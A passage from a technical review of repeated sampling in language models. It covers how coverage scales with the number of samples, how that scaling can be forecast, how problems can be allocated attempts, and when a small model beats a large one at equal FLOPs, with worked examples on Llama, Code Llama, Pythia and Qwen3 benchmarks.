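2. In that region, (1 − *p*)^*k* is close to e^(−*kp*), and *f*(*p*) is close to *gp*^(*b* − 1).
3. Substituting *u* = *kp* takes a factor of *k*^−*b* outside the integral. The remaining integral, of *u*^(*b* − 1)e^(−*u*), is Γ(*b*) by definition.

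The second direction uses the same substitution in reverse. If the integral shrinks as *k*^−*b*, the density *f* must follow the matching power law near zero. This step requires that no group of problems has a success rate of exactly zero and that *f* does not oscillate wildly near zero. Without these conditions, the curve still determines the share of problems below any small success rate, but not the density at each point.

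The exponent *b* therefore measures how strongly success rates are concentrated near zero. If *b* is below 1, their density grows without limit as the success rate approaches zero, and coverage improves slowly. If *b* is 1, the density levels off at a positive value. This happens, for example, when success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives a miss rate of 1/(*k* + 1). If every problem has a success rate of at least some positive minimum, the miss rate eventually falls exponentially rather than as a power law.

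Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on the Pythia results for MATH. The curves for individual problems fell exponentially, while their average followed a power law whose exponent *b* ranged from 0.194 for the 70-million-parameter model to 0.370 for the 12-billion-parameter model. Once coverage is high, halving the miss rate takes about 36 times as many samples with the smaller model and 6.5 times as many with the larger one.

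### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a convenient description of varied difficulty, because its two parameters α and β can produce many shapes between 0 and 1. Its mean is α/(α + β), and near zero its density behaves like *p*^(α − 1), so *b* = α. Suppose a benchmark's success rates follow Beta(0.3, 2.7), which has a mean of 10%. The miss rate after *k* samples is then a product of *k* fractions:

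miss rate = (2.7/3) × (3.7/4) × (4.7/5) × …

The next table compares this benchmark with one on which the model has a success rate of exactly 10% on every problem.

| Samples per problem | Coverage, success rates from Beta(0.3, 2.7) | Coverage, every success rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 39% | 65% |
| 100 | 68% | 99.997% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 100% |

These benchmarks have the same single-attempt accuracy, but after 100 samples about a third of the problems on the Beta benchmark remain unsolved, compared with almost none on the other. On the Beta benchmark, each tenfold increase in samples roughly halves the miss rate, because 10^0.3 is about 2. About 36% of its problems have success rates below 1%, and 18% are below 0.1%. The miss rates at 100 and 1,000 samples, 32% and 16%, are close to these shares, as the threshold argument predicts.

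Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that real benchmarks have so many problems with success rates near zero because designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, or because researchers are more likely to pursue and publish a curve with a neat pattern. If either is right, the exponent partly reflects how people assembled the problems. Removing every problem with a success rate below 1% from the Beta benchmark would eventually turn its power law into an exponential, with no change to the model.

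### Three formulas and where they fail

Brown and colleagues fitted the curve without assuming anything about individual problems. The Beta formula starts from the distribution of difficulty across problems, and it also describes small *k*, where the power law is only approximate. Levi derives nearly the same formula from a toy model that has memorised every answer but sometimes fails to retrieve it. Each problem has its own failure rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. Because this distribution describes failures instead of successes, α and β swap roles, and the exponent at large *k* is Levi's β, which is around 0.35 in fits to Brown and colleagues' curves.

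| Formula | Coverage after *k* samples | Limit as *k* grows |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | exp(−*ak*^−*b*) | 100% |
| Beta distribution of success rates | 1 − Γ(α + β)Γ(β + *k*) / [Γ(β)Γ(α + β + *k*)] | 100% |
| Levi | *M* × (1 − the same fraction with α and β swapped) | *M* |

The extra factor *M* is a ceiling for problems that the model will never solve.

Levi also shows that the same curves can be fitted at large *k* by assuming instead that all problems are equally hard but successive attempts overlap more and more, so that *k* attempts count as fewer than *k* independent ones. For example, if the *i*th attempt counts as 1/√*i* of an independent attempt, 100 attempts count as about 19. A good fit to the average curve therefore doesn't establish why the curve has that shape. Here the spread of difficulty is the better explanation, because Brown and colleagues drew their samples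 independently and the curves for single problems fall exponentially. Correlated attempts could still matter for systems that reuse earlier answers.

Brown and colleagues report that the formulas fail in some cases, most strikingly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of 130 problems that require formal proofs. They don't give a cause, but any smooth formula is hard to fit to a small benchmark, because a few hard problems determine the curve at high sample counts. The power law also cannot continue forever on a fixed set of problems. Once only the hardest solvable problem is left, the remaining miss rate falls exponentially at that problem's rate.

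The curve is harder to estimate for problems that a model never solves. None of the eight Pythia models solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples per problem, so there was no curve to fit. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that Llama-3-70B-Instruct did much better but still failed on 87 of the 140 problems. Ten thousand failures are compatible with any success rate up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence, so we cannot tell from them whether a problem is impossible for the model or just very hard. The estimated miss rate at 1,000 samples is 71% if the 87 success rates are treated as zero, and 68% under a common statistical adjustment that assumes they are small but positive.

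In principle, a model that gives every possible text some probability will eventually write the right answer, so Brown and colleagues expect full coverage with unlimited samples. However, their 70-billion-parameter model never reached 100% on the grade-school math problems in GSM8K because one reference answer was incorrect.

### Forecasting from few samples

Measuring coverage at 10,000 samples directly requires at least 10,000 samples per problem. Drawing perhaps 50 and extrapolating takes less compute. The simplest way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to the measured curve on logarithmic axes.

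Kazdan and colleagues list several faults in this method. Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors and are equally noisy, but the points on this curve come from the same samples and differ in how noisy they are. The term that determines the miss rate at large *k* may also be too small to notice at small *k*. For example, if the miss rate is 0.8/*k* + 0.1/*k*^0.2, the first term dominates at the start. A line on log-log axes through the values at 1 and 10 samples predicts a miss rate of 0.06% at 10,000 samples, but the true value is 1.6%, about 28 times higher.

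Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit the distribution of success rates and compute the curve from it. A problem with no successes among *N* samples could have a success rate anywhere between zero and roughly 1/*N*, so the method counts the problems in this lowest range and chooses a distribution that puts that share there. On synthetic data with a known exponent, the method had about a tenth of the relative error of curve fitting, and it needed two to four orders of magnitude less inference compute for the same accuracy. On the Pythia data, Schaeffer and colleagues showed only that the two methods agree when both use all the samples, so the saving is less certain for real models.

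Kazdan and colleagues later found that this method puts too much weight on success rates near zero and so predicts too little coverage. They showed this with 10,000 simulated problems whose success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their replacement picks the α and β that make the raw success counts most likely. It calculates that likelihood with the beta-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of *s* successes in *n* attempts on a problem whose success rate comes from Beta(α, β). Problems with no successes need no special treatment, and problems can have different numbers of attempts.

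This flexibility lets researchers concentrate samples on hard problems. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues justify the rule by deriving the best allocation for a simpler estimator. To predict coverage at *k*, that allocation puts the most attempts on problems with success rates near 1/(2*k*), or 0.05% for *k* = 1,000. An easy problem needs few attempts, because the model will almost certainly solve it within *k* samples whether its success rate is 25% or 75%.

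They tested the combined method on MATH and CodeContests, using the 10,000 samples per problem from Brown and colleagues as the ground truth. With 10,000 samples for a whole benchmark, or roughly 50 to 100 per problem, it forecast coverage more accurately than the older methods. Straight-line regression did worst and often predicted coverage above 100%. As they describe it, this regression fits a straight line to the logarithm of coverage, whereas the formula of Brown and colleagues can never exceed 100%, so the poor result is little evidence about that formula. They could not isolate the benefit of the sampling rule on real data, although it helped greatly in simulations with a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

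More data doesn't guarantee a correct forecast either. Kazdan and colleagues prove that their estimate converges to the best-fitting Beta distribution as samples accumulate, but the benchmark's real success rates may not follow any Beta distribution. They also tested only up to 10,000 samples, which is too few to measure success rates below about 0.01%.

Singh and Singh identify a more basic limit. The miss rate at *k* is the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, a polynomial of degree *k* in *p*. Success counts from *N* samples per problem determine the averages of polynomials up to degree *N*, but in general nothing beyond that. Two benchmarks can therefore produce identical counts, even with unlimited problems, and still have different coverage at *k* greater than *N*. In one of their examples with *N* = 64, the first benchmark has evenly spread success rates, and its miss rate follows a power law.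 The second has a finite set of carefully chosen success rates, and its miss rate eventually falls exponentially. Drawing more samples per problem can distinguish the two benchmarks.

They calculated the size of this ambiguity for four sets of results from Brown and colleagues, ignoring noise from the limited number of problems. With 16 samples per problem, the highest miss rate at *k* = 1,000 compatible with the counts was between 1.5 and 2,612 times the lowest. The factor was 183 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH and 2,612 for the 70-billion-parameter version. With 64 samples, the MATH ranges shrank to about 3%. For these benchmarks, 64 samples could therefore be enough to forecast the miss rate at 1,000, but a forecast from 16 would need strong assumptions about the distribution.

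The beta-binomial method supplies such assumptions, with mixed results. On three of the four sets, its estimate of the miss rate was a tolerable 4.5% to 29% above the top of the plausible range. On GSM8K, it underestimated the miss rate by a factor of at least 85. One problem there had 13 successes in 10,000 attempts, while every other problem had a success rate above 20%. A smooth distribution fitted to so many easy problems assigns almost no probability to one that hard, yet that problem accounts for nearly all the misses at 1,000 samples.

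### Stopping at the first success

In the curves so far, every problem gets all *k* samples. With a reliable verifier, a system can stop sampling for a problem as soon as it has a correct answer, so it reaches the same coverage with less compute.

*More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar et al., 2026) studies how to divide a total number of attempts among many problems. One option is to keep trying a problem until the model solves it, then move to the next. The average number of attempts per problem is then the average of 1/*p*, which is infinite when *b* is below 1. In practice, a few nearly impossible problems use up the available attempts, and the number of solved problems grows only as the total number of attempts to the power *b*.

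Their alternative, Reset-and-Discard, gives each unsolved problem one attempt per round and removes problems once they are solved. A failure is evidence that a problem is hard, so it is usually better to try a problem with fewer failures next. In the Beta(0.3, 2.7) example, the chance of success on the next attempt is 10% for an untried problem, 2.3% after ten failures and 0.3% after 100. Meir and colleagues prove that one attempt per round is best for any distribution of difficulty if attempts are independent and nothing else indicates which problems are hard.

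The coverage curve gives the expected number of attempts. In each round, the model attempts every unsolved problem once, so the average number of attempts per problem after *n* rounds is the sum of the miss rates after 0 through *n* − 1 rounds. In the Beta example, the model reaches 68% coverage with an average of 44 attempts per problem instead of 100, and 84% with 230 instead of 1,000. The reduction grows with *k* because most of the later attempts in the fixed scheme go to problems the model has already solved.

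Meir and colleagues recorded up to 100 attempts per problem and reshuffled the results to simulate both policies. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, Reset-and-Discard reached 81% coverage after one round, compared with 34% for solving problems to completion with the same number of attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, using the agent runs from Brown and colleagues, it reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

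These factors are large in large part because the baseline can get stuck on one problem, which is especially wasteful. A system that allows at most 100 attempts per problem and stops at the first success uses exactly as many attempts as 100 rounds of Reset-and-Discard and solves the same problems. Working in rounds removes the need to choose a limit beforehand, and if the budget runs out early, the easier problems tend to be finished already.

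The rounds also give an estimate of the exponent *b*. If success rates follow a Beta distribution, the number of unsolved problems divided by the number solved in the next round rises linearly from round to round, with slope 1/*b*. From the first 15 rounds on HumanEval, Meir and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.34 for the same Llama model, which agrees with the value from the measured curve at large *k*.

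However, fewer attempts do not always use fewer FLOPs, because returning to a problem in every round means repeating the prefill unless the server keeps the cache between rounds. In the Beta example, 44 attempts that each reread the prompt use more FLOPs than 100 attempts that share one reading if the prompt is more than about 1.3 times as long as the answer. If the prompt is ten times as long as the answer, they use over four times as many. Drawing several samples per visit reduces the repeated prefill but adds some unnecessary attempts on problems that the first sample would have solved.

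## Drawing equal-FLOP curves and finding where the larger model wins

Once each model has a coverage curve and a FLOP count, comparing them at equal cost takes seven steps:

1. Draw samples from each model on the same problems. With *n* samples per problem, a success rate below 1/*n* will probably look like zero, as *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) points out. That study drew at least 16,384 samples per problem because it needed coverage at 10,000. The cheaper model needs more samples so that both curves reach the same budget. Hassid and colleagues drew 2,000 per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model and 200 from a 70-billion-parameter one.
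2. Count the tokens that each model actually reads and writes.
3. Convert each number of samples *k* into FLOPs, counting the prompt once if the samples share a prefill.
4. Plot coverage, or selection accuracy, against FLOPs on a logarithmic axis. Add each model's score at temperature zero as a separate point, because a single answer at that setting is usually better than a single random sample.
5. Take the upper envelope, which is the highest curve at each budget.
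6. Estimate the uncertainty by redrawing the set of problems at random, with replacement, many times. Use the same redrawn set for both models, and recompute both curves each time.
7. Read off the budget at which the envelope passes from one model to another, and its spread across the redraws. If the curves never cross, report the range of budgets that the samples cover.

Step 2 matters because small models often write more. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 76.6% of AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and averaged 13,275 tokens per answer, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 40.0% and averaged 14,990. Based on parameter count alone, one answer from the larger model takes as many FLOPs as 19 from the smaller. Accounting for answer length lowers the ratio to 17, and including attention lowers it further.

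Long answers can also fail for reasons unrelated to reasoning. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL models, which can read images, and found that the small ones often failed to give the final answer in the required format after long reasoning. A second stage that extracts the answer fixes this, but both models in a comparison need the same fix. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) compares an ordinary 0.8-billion-parameter model with a version that runs some of its layers more than once. Forcing only the ordinary model to finish its answers raised its score from 44% to 54%, above the looped version's 48%. When both had to finish, the looped version scored higher at equal FLOPs, 57.3% to 54.8%.

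The redraws in step 6 capture only the variation from the choice of problems. Hariri and colleagues point out that they leave out the variation from generating new answers, and that measuring it requires fresh runs or a resampling scheme that also redraws the answers.

### A worked example with Code Llama

Hassid and colleagues published enough numbers to follow most of this procedure by hand. They ran the four Code Llama models on APPS, a set of 5,000 programming problems with unit tests, split into three difficulty levels. For a 128-token text, they report 3.29 trillion FLOPs for the 13B model and 17.6 trillion for the 70B model, so *r* is 5.35. They count the same FLOPs for every sample, with no reduction for a shared prompt, so the 13B model gets 5 samples for one from the 70B model and 10 for two.

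The next table applies this to the 1,000 introductory problems. The 13B figures are interpolations between published values.

| Samples from the 70B model | 13B samples for the same FLOPs | Coverage, 70B | Coverage, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 22.6% | 25.2% |
| 2 | 10 | 30.5% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 21 | 38.1% | 38.7% |
| 16 | 85 | 52.5% | 49.8% |

The 13B model has higher coverage at small budgets, and the 70B model overtakes it at a budget of about five 70B samples per problem, though a crossover anywhere from two to ten samples would fit the data. The range is wide because the gap between the models changes by only about one percentage point each time the budget doubles, so an error of one point in the gap moves the crossover by roughly a factor of two. With 1,000 problems, the standard error of each coverage value is up to 1.5 points.

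The other two models hardly appear on the envelope. The 7B model has the highest curve only at budgets too small for one answer from the 13B model. The 34B model never has the highest curve, because two samples from the 13B model use fewer FLOPs than one from the 34B and solve more problems (16.3% against 12.6%). The 13B model stays ahead over the range the published values cover.

### The rule for one problem

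For a single problem with known success rates, the comparison needs no graph. Let p_small and p_large be the chances that one sample from each model is correct. If the large model answers once and the small model gets *k* attempts for the same FLOPs, the small model is the better choice when

1 − (1 − p_small)^*k* > p_large,

which is the same as

p_small > 1 − (1 − p_large)^(1/*k*).

For Llama 3 8B and 70B, *k* is 8.8 if the model reprocesses the prompt for every sample, and 16.6 if it processes the prompt once and the prompt is as long as each answer. The table gives the success rate the small model needs in each case.

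| Large model's success rate | Needed with 8.8 samples | Needed with 16.6 samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.63% |
| 50% | 7.6% | 4.1% |
| 90% | 23% | 13% |
| 99% | 41% | 24% |

In the first two rows, the required rate is close to the large model's rate divided by *k*. This is because the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is about *k* × p_small when that product is small. On hard problems, the rule therefore reduces to

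p_large / p_small < *k*,

and without a shared prompt, *k* equals the cost ratio *r*. If the large model is nine times as expensive and twenty times as likely to succeed, it is the better choice. If it is only three times as likely to succeed, the small model is.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same ratio in another form. It divides the dollar cost of one attempt by the success rate to get the expected cost of sampling until the model answers correctly. The small model's expected cost is lower whenever p_large / p_small is below the cost ratio, on easy and hard problems alike. If the large model succeeds 50% of the time and the cost ratio is 8.8, the small model breaks even at a success rate of 5.7% instead of 7.6%. The same arithmetic applies to FLOPs.

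The rule extends to any number of large-model samples *S*. If every sample rereads the prompt, the small model gets *rS* attempts and wins when

(1 − p_small)^(*rS*) < (1 − p_large)^*S*.

Taking the *S*th root of both sides removes *S*, so the model that does better on that problem at one budget does better at every budget. A shared prompt can produce a crossover, because it helps the small model most when the large one has drawn few samples. Suppose the small model has a 5% success rate per sample, the large model has a 50% rate, and the prompt is as long as the answer. With the compute the large model needs for one sample, the small model can draw 16.6 samples and has a 57% chance of success, compared with the large model's 50%. With the compute for two large-model samples, the small model can draw 25.4 and has a 73% chance, slightly below the large model's 75%.

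On a whole benchmark, curves can also cross because the problems differ in difficulty. At small budgets, the comparison depends on the easy problems. Once both models have solved those, it depends on the hard ones, where the ratio of success rates may be different.

### Why average success rates mislead

The ratio rule can pick the wrong model when it is applied to average success rates, which are all that most papers report. On the introductory APPS problems, one sample is correct 4.5% of the time for the 7B model and 22.6% for the 70B model. The 70B model's success rate is 5.0 times as high, but each sample takes 10.4 times as much compute, so the rule predicts that the 7B model will win. However, ten samples from the 7B model reach only about 19% coverage, which is below the 70B model's 22.6% with one sample.

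The rule fails here because the 7B model's successes are concentrated on relatively few problems, where extra samples soon add nothing.

A better test is how many samples the small model needs to match the large model's coverage. On the introductory APPS problems, the 7B model needs about 15 samples to match one from the 70B model, but the budget allows only 10.

The 7B model does much better on easier tasks. On HumanEval, ten of its samples reach about 62% coverage, against 47% for one sample from the 70B model. The lead shrinks to 3 points at 16 samples from the 70B model and to 1 point at 64. Hassid and colleagues found the small models ahead at every budget they tested on HumanEval and on MBPP, a set of 500 short Python tasks, and the same was true of Llama 3 8B against 70B. They could not tell whether the larger models would overtake the smaller ones at higher budgets, though the gap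 seems more likely to be narrowing because all the models are approaching a similar ceiling.

On the hardest APPS problems, the 7B model's success rate is 0.1% and the 70B model's is 1.7%. Allowing for rounding, the 70B model's rate is at least 11 times higher, which exceeds the ratio of their FLOPs per sample, so the 7B model loses at equal FLOPs. The 13B model still beats the 70B model on these problems. Hassid and colleagues report a margin of about 5 points at equal running time, but their published values give only about one point at equal FLOPs. All these results rely on unit tests to pick out a working program.

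### Llama 3 on four benchmarks

Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, counting the FLOPs for processing the prompt only once per problem. The 8B model did better at every fixed FLOP budget on MATH, GSM8K and MiniF2F-MATH, but the 70B model was almost always better on CodeContests.

"Every fixed budget" covers only budgets up to the FLOPs needed for roughly 1,100 samples from the 70B model. The 8B curve ends there because the two models drew equal numbers of samples, so there are no 8B results to compare with the rest of the 70B curve.

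The rule for single problems explains most of the contrast. GSM8K is easy for both models. Brown and colleagues found that the 8B model's success rate was at least 75% on 84 of the 128 problems and between 25% and 75% on another 29. At a 25% success rate, 8.8 attempts give a 92% chance of a correct answer, and at 75% they make one almost certain. A single answer from the 70B model can hardly do better. The 8B model gets more than 8.8 attempts at this budget because it processes the five worked examples in the prompt only once.

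At the largest budgets, the results depend on a few hard GSM8K problems, including the one with the incorrect reference answer. The 8B model gave that wrong answer and the 70B model never did, so the 8B model's coverage is 0.8 points higher than it should be.

On CodeContests, the result implies that the 70B model's success rates are more than about nine times the 8B model's on the problems that matter. Brown and colleagues don't explain why, but small advantages may compound over long solutions. Suppose the large model gets each step right 90% of the time and the small one 70%. On a problem with three steps, their success rates are 73% and 34%, a ratio of 2.1. With nine steps, they are 39% and 4%, a ratio of 9.6. The large model is then the better choice, because it uses only 8.8 times as much compute per attempt. Formal proofs also need every step to be right, but the 200-token limit on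 MiniF2F answers allowed only short proofs.

### Curves with the same shape

Brown and colleagues noticed that the coverage curves of models from the same family have similar shapes when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic axis. To check, they took the highest single-sample coverage in the family and shifted each curve left until it passed through that value at one sample. The shifted curves nearly coincided, so raising coverage from one given level to another takes roughly the same multiple of samples for every model in the family.

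Suppose the small model always needs exactly *m* times as many samples as the large one for the same coverage. At equal FLOPs, it gets *r* times as many samples, ignoring the FLOPs spent on the prompt. The curves would then never cross, because the small model would win at every budget if *m* is below *r* and lose at every budget if *m* is above *r*. This fits the results of Brown and colleagues, where one model was ahead at all or almost all budgets on each benchmark.

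A formula in *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests where the shared shape could come from. It borrows from the theory of educational testing, giving each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty *z* and a discrimination *d*, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. The success rate is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*d*(θ − *z*))).

On a hard problem, θ is far below *z* and *p* is close to e^(*d*(θ − *z*)), so raising the ability by Δ multiplies the success rate by about e^(*d*Δ). The larger model therefore needs fewer samples by that factor. If *d* is the same for all problems, the factor is the same for every hard problem, and the larger model's curve is shifted horizontally on a logarithmic axis.

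The published Code Llama results show that the shift is only approximate. The table gives the number of 7B samples needed to match each 70B sample, again estimated by interpolation.

| Samples from the 70B model | 7B samples per 70B sample, HumanEval | 7B samples per 70B sample, APPS introductory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 15 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 20 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 27 |
| 16 | 6.4 | more than 31 |

The number rises with the budget on both benchmarks, so the large model improves relative to the small one as both draw more samples. On HumanEval the number stays below the cost ratio of 10.4, and on APPS it is above that ratio from the start, so neither comparison has a crossover in this range. For the 13B model on introductory APPS problems, the number starts below that model's cost ratio and later exceeds it, which produces the crossover in the worked example.

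The power-law fits by Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that the curves differ by more than a horizontal shift. Such a shift would leave the exponent *b* unchanged, but their exponents for Pythia on MATH nearly double from the smallest model to the largest. If that pattern continued to large *k*, the larger model would eventually overtake the smaller one at equal FLOPs, whatever the ratio of their compute per sample. Overlaying the curves so that they all meet at one point also makes them look more alike near that point than they are.

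### Pythia, Llemma and the missing reward model

Wu and colleagues measured selection accuracy instead of coverage. They trained five Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on grade-school arithmetic and tested them on GSM8K. A reward model scored every answer, and the system returned the final answer with the highest total score, a method called weighted majority voting. From the best model size at each budget, they fitted

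log₁₀ *C* = 1.19 log₁₀ *N* + 2.03,

where *C* is the budget per question in FLOPs and *N* is the best number of parameters.

For a budget of 2⁴⁴ FLOPs, or 1.76 × 10¹³, log₁₀ *C* is 13.25. This gives log₁₀ *N* = (13.25 − 2.03) / 1.19 = 9.43, so *N* is about 2.7 billion parameters, close to the size of Pythia-2.8B. At 2*N* FLOPs per token, the budget is enough for about 3,300 tokens, or roughly 19 answers of 170 tokens, the length implied by the paper's FLOP figures for another model on GSM8K.

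According to this formula, if the budget grows tenfold, the model should be 6.9 times larger and generate only 1.4 times as many tokens. Most extra compute should therefore go into model size, with the number of answers staying around 20. However, the formula is based on five model sizes and one easy benchmark, and at 2⁴⁷ FLOPs it already gives a model size of 15 billion parameters, larger than any model in the experiment.

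Brown and colleagues found no crossover on the same benchmark. They used different model families, but they also measured success differently. Coverage keeps rising with more samples, while voting levels off at a limit that depends on the model.

Wu and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llemma, a family of models specialised for mathematics, with 7 and 34 billion parameters. They used both ordinary sampling and their own tree search, REBASE. In REBASE, the model writes several versions of the first step of a solution, and a reward model scores each one. REBASE then divides the next round of continuations among the partial solutions, giving far more to those with high scores. With their settings, if there were eight continuations to divide between two partial solutions, one scoring 0.8 would get seven and one scoring 0.6 would get one. The process repeats until all the solutions are complete.

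They report that the 7B model needed about half as many FLOPs as the 34B model to reach similar accuracy. The next table shows their results on 500 MATH problems, with 32 answers per problem from the 7B model and 8 from the 34B.

| Method | 7B accuracy | 7B FLOPs (trillions) | 34B accuracy | 34B FLOPs (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 41.0% | 125 | 39.9% | 152 |
| Weighted vote | 43.5% | 125 | 41.0% | 152 |
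| REBASE with weighted vote | 46.8% | 148 | 42.9% | 177 |

Wu and colleagues report identical FLOPs for the plain vote and the weighted vote, although only the weighted vote uses a reward model, which means they did not count the reward model's computation. The omission is large because the reward model has 34 billion parameters and reads every answer. Reading an answer takes about as many FLOPs as the 34B model uses to write one, or nearly five times as many as the 7B model uses.

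Counting one reward-model pass per answer raises the compute for the weighted vote to about 730 trillion FLOPs for the 7B model and 300 trillion for the 34B. With 730 trillion, the 34B model could generate and score about 19 answers. Interpolating between its results at 8 and 64 answers gives an accuracy of about 43%, the same as the 7B model's. A similar calculation for REBASE also gives a tie. Plain majority voting needs no reward model, and with it the 7B model leads by 1.1 points, which is within the noise for 500 problems. The finding that the smaller model needs half the FLOPs therefore depends heavily on leaving out the reward model's compute.

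REBASE beat ordinary sampling for both model sizes, but it may not always do so. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) compared several well-known strategies on eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that the best strategy depended on the type of model, the difficulty of the problem and the compute budget.

### Newer models

The 2024 experiments used models that wrote short answers. Current models reason for thousands of tokens and solve far more problems on the first attempt, but repeated sampling still helps them. Hariri and colleagues tested 20 configurations of open reasoning models on 120 competition problems. Median coverage rose from 56% with one sample to 82% with 80 samples.

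Sadhukhan and colleagues ran the closest replication of the size comparison, testing Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on AIME 2024. They fixed the maximum answer length and varied the number of attempts. When they counted only FLOPs, drawing many samples from a small model reached high coverage with the least compute, as Brown and colleagues had found for mathematics. When they also counted memory traffic, a 14-billion-parameter model with fewer attempts was more efficient.

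The FLOP result for Qwen3 is plausible given the models' accuracy. The 32B model's average success rate is about twice that of the 1.7B model, but one of its answers takes as many FLOPs as roughly 17 from the smaller model. The gap between these two ratios is much wider than it was on APPS, where the averages were misleading, so they are less likely to mislead here.

Small models look worse when each model gives a single answer. *Rethinking Model Efficiency* found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model improved with longer outputs, while the smaller models did not improve consistently. It concludes that a large model with short outputs is often more efficient. *There Is No Free Loop* reaches a similar conclusion about rerunning a model's layers. Qwen3-14B scored significantly higher on MATH-500 than a looped Qwen3-8B and took about 1.3 times as long. Both results are compatible with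 the findings on repeated sampling, because a longer answer or a repeated layer doesn't give the model another independent attempt.

For code, there is less evidence on newer models. *Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) compares many answers from a 7-billion-parameter model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model on Python and C# tasks. However, its budget is running time, and the large model runs on four GPUs while the small one runs on one. Equal time can therefore mean up to four times as much computation for the large model, so the design doesn't test the equal-FLOP result of Hassid and colleagues.

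The AIME results are also less certain than the older ones. The test set has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points of coverage, and one lucky success can move a crossover budget several-fold.

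## Choosing one answer from many candidates

Most of the comparisons so far measure coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any candidate answer is correct. On competition mathematics, a user who has to pick one answer without an answer key loses more than half of the problems a small model solves by that measure.

### Voting and scoring

Three selection methods are common when nothing can certify an answer:

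- Majority voting returns the final answer that the most samples reach.
- In best-of-*n*, a reward model scores every sample, and the system returns the answer from the highest-scoring one.
- Weighted voting returns the answer with the highest total score.

The methods can choose different answers from the same samples. Suppose four of ten samples answer 12 with scores of 0.3 each, three answer 15 with scores of 0.6 each, and the other three all give different answers, one of which scores 0.9. Majority voting returns 12. Weighted voting returns 15 because its scores total 1.8, against 1.2 for the majority answer. Best-of-*n* returns the lone answer that scored 0.9.

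Wu and colleagues tested all three methods with Llama 3 8B on 500 MATH problems, using a reward model with 34 billion parameters. A single answer at temperature zero was right 29.6% of the time. With 32 samples, majority voting reached 35.4%, weighted voting 39.5% and best-of-*n* 39.7%. With 256 samples, best-of-*n* reached only 41.9%.

Brown and colleagues found a similar plateau on 128 MATH problems with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The selection method that gained the most over that range rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

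Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems and found it sound in over 90% of cases, even on problems that the model rarely solved. A better verifier could therefore identify some of the correct answers that current selection methods miss.

Llama 3 8B leads the 70B model in coverage on MATH and GSM8K, but loses that lead when existing selection methods choose the answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) reanalyses the same samples and gives averages comparing the 8B model's selected answers with a single answer from the 70B model.

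| Benchmark | 8B, coverage with 10,000 samples | 8B, one selected answer | 70B, one random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 98% | about 41% | 48% |
| GSM8K | 100% | 87% (majority vote) | 93% |

In these results, taking more 8B samples never makes up for the lack of a verifier, and the 8B model is the better choice only when the budget is too small for one 70B answer. The margins are six or seven points, about eight of the 128 problems, so their exact size is uncertain.

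### Why voting stops improving

Wu and colleagues prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of majority voting converges to the share of problems on which the model's most likely answer is correct. The most likely answer is the one a sample is most likely to end in, whatever the reasoning before it.

The proof uses the gap δ between the probabilities of the most likely answer and the runner-up. Each new sample extends the most likely answer's lead over the runner-up by δ votes on average. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random variables, the chance that another given answer is level or ahead after *n* samples is at most exp(−*n*δ²/2). The sum of these bounds over all other possible answers also shrinks exponentially with *n*. The rate depends heavily on δ. Reducing the bound for one answer to 5% takes about 40 samples if δ is 40 percentage points and about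 600 if it is 10.

Weighted voting also converges, but to the answer with the highest product of π(*a*) and mean reward-model score. A correct answer with a probability of 30% and a mean score of 0.8 (product 0.24) beats a wrong one with 50% and 0.4 (product 0.20). Wu and colleagues say that any reward model better than random raises the limiting accuracy. This is certain only if the correct answer has the highest mean score on each problem. A reward model that is better on average could still make weighted voting fail on some problems that plain voting gets right.

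Bay and Yearick point out that voting becomes less accurate with more samples on problems where the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A vote among 11 samples is right 25% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 2% of the time. Coverage on the same problem rises from 40% with one sample to nearly 100%.

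They measured both quantities with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using 256 samples on each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage reached 88%. Voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, compared with 27% for a single sample. The correct answer made up more than half of the samples on only 20% of the problems. Voting solved another 25% of the problems because the wrong answers were scattered enough that the correct one was still the most common.

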